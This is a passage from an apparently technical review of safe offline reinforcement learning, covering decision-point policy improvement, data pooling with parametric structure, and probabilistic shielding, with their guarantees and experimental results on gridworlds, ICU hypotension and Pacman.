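In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) change the policy only in states where the evidence clearly favours some action. An action qualifies if the log contains at least N examples of it in that state and their average return is at least the state's overall average. Where no action qualifies, the algorithm defers to the person or system that made the decisions before. In the three-action example, only B qualifies, since A is below average and C has too few examples. The new policy therefore always chooses B, whereas SPIBB still chooses C 5% of the time.

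The margin in their guarantee is

V/(1 − γ) × √( log(K/δ) / N )

where K is the number of combinations of state and action with at least N examples. Rarely visited states do not widen it. With the settings of the earlier table and 25 states, a margin of 0.1 requires at most about 276,000 examples per combination, compared with 32 million for SPIBB. That is still far more than anyone uses. With N = 50, the margin could be as large as 7.

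Averaging whole returns also helps when a good action leads to many different states. The log may contain many examples of the action but few visits to each resulting state. A method that penalises every rarely visited state would reject the action, while Decision Points can accept it.

Sharma and colleagues tested Decision Points on a ten-by-ten grid with 10 to 500 trajectories. The behaviour policy was optimal except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. Decision Points matched the other methods on average and did better in the worst 5% of runs. This test is ideal for a method that makes only a few changes, because the behaviour policy's mistakes were few, serious and consistent.

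They also applied it to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, treating patients as similar if their measurements lay within a set distance of each other. With N = 50, the policy deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, and it was the only learned policy with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own. This estimate comes from logged data, so it has the weaknesses described for the sepsis policies. Still, a clinician can review a short list of changes much more easily than a complete policy. The version for continuous measurements improves each decision separately and does not plan several steps ahead.

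### Using known structure

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) raises the counts by pooling data. On a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. If the log contains 8 examples of a move in each of 25 squares, the algorithm can treat them as 200 examples of the same event. The user has to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

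A second technique removes actions that cannot be optimal. The algorithm uses the rewards and the list of possible transitions to calculate the best outcome an action could lead to and the worst outcome the agent could be forced to accept in that state. If the action's best outcome is worse than the outcome the agent could be forced to accept, the algorithm can reject the action without any data.

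Engelen and colleagues ran both techniques 1,024 times on each of five problems, mostly with N = 200. Pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in a gridworld and a rock-paper-scissors game. Removing actions had about the same effect in the two problems where it applied. A more exact way of finding useless actions was impractical because one program took six hours to check one action in one state, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

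Pooling can make bad runs worse, because a wrong estimate affects every state that shares it. In three of the problems, the worst runs fell further below the behaviour policy than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced the losses in rock-paper-scissors and kept most of the savings in data. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the guaranteed margin, but in a taxi-driving problem that margin was about 2,895, so this is little reassurance.

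### Shielding the fallback policy

SPIBB assumes that the behaviour policy is an acceptable fallback. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) drops this assumption by adding a shield, a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which states are goals and which transitions are possible. The algorithm uses the log to calculate a range for each transition probability. It then blocks an action if the worst-case chance of failing to reach a goal safely, given those ranges, is above a limit. The shield applies to both the new policy and the fallback.

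Experiments compared shielded and ordinary SPIBB on four problems, with 1,000 runs each and N between 3 and 7. The shield generally helped most on small logs, especially in the worst 1% of runs. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

Much of the benefit on small logs probably comes from information the user supplies. In the random problems, which have about 800 possible transitions, five examples of an action give a range of about ±0.98 around each estimated probability, which rules out almost nothing. The shield then depends mainly on knowing which actions can lead to an unsafe state, which ordinary SPIBB does not know. When no action meets the limit, the algorithm allows those closest to it, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

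The shield can also block a rewarding action that carries a small risk, and it does not add up risks over time. With a 20% limit, it could allow five actions in a row that each carry a 10% chance of disaster, as long as a safe route remained after each. The chance of surviving all five is 59%.
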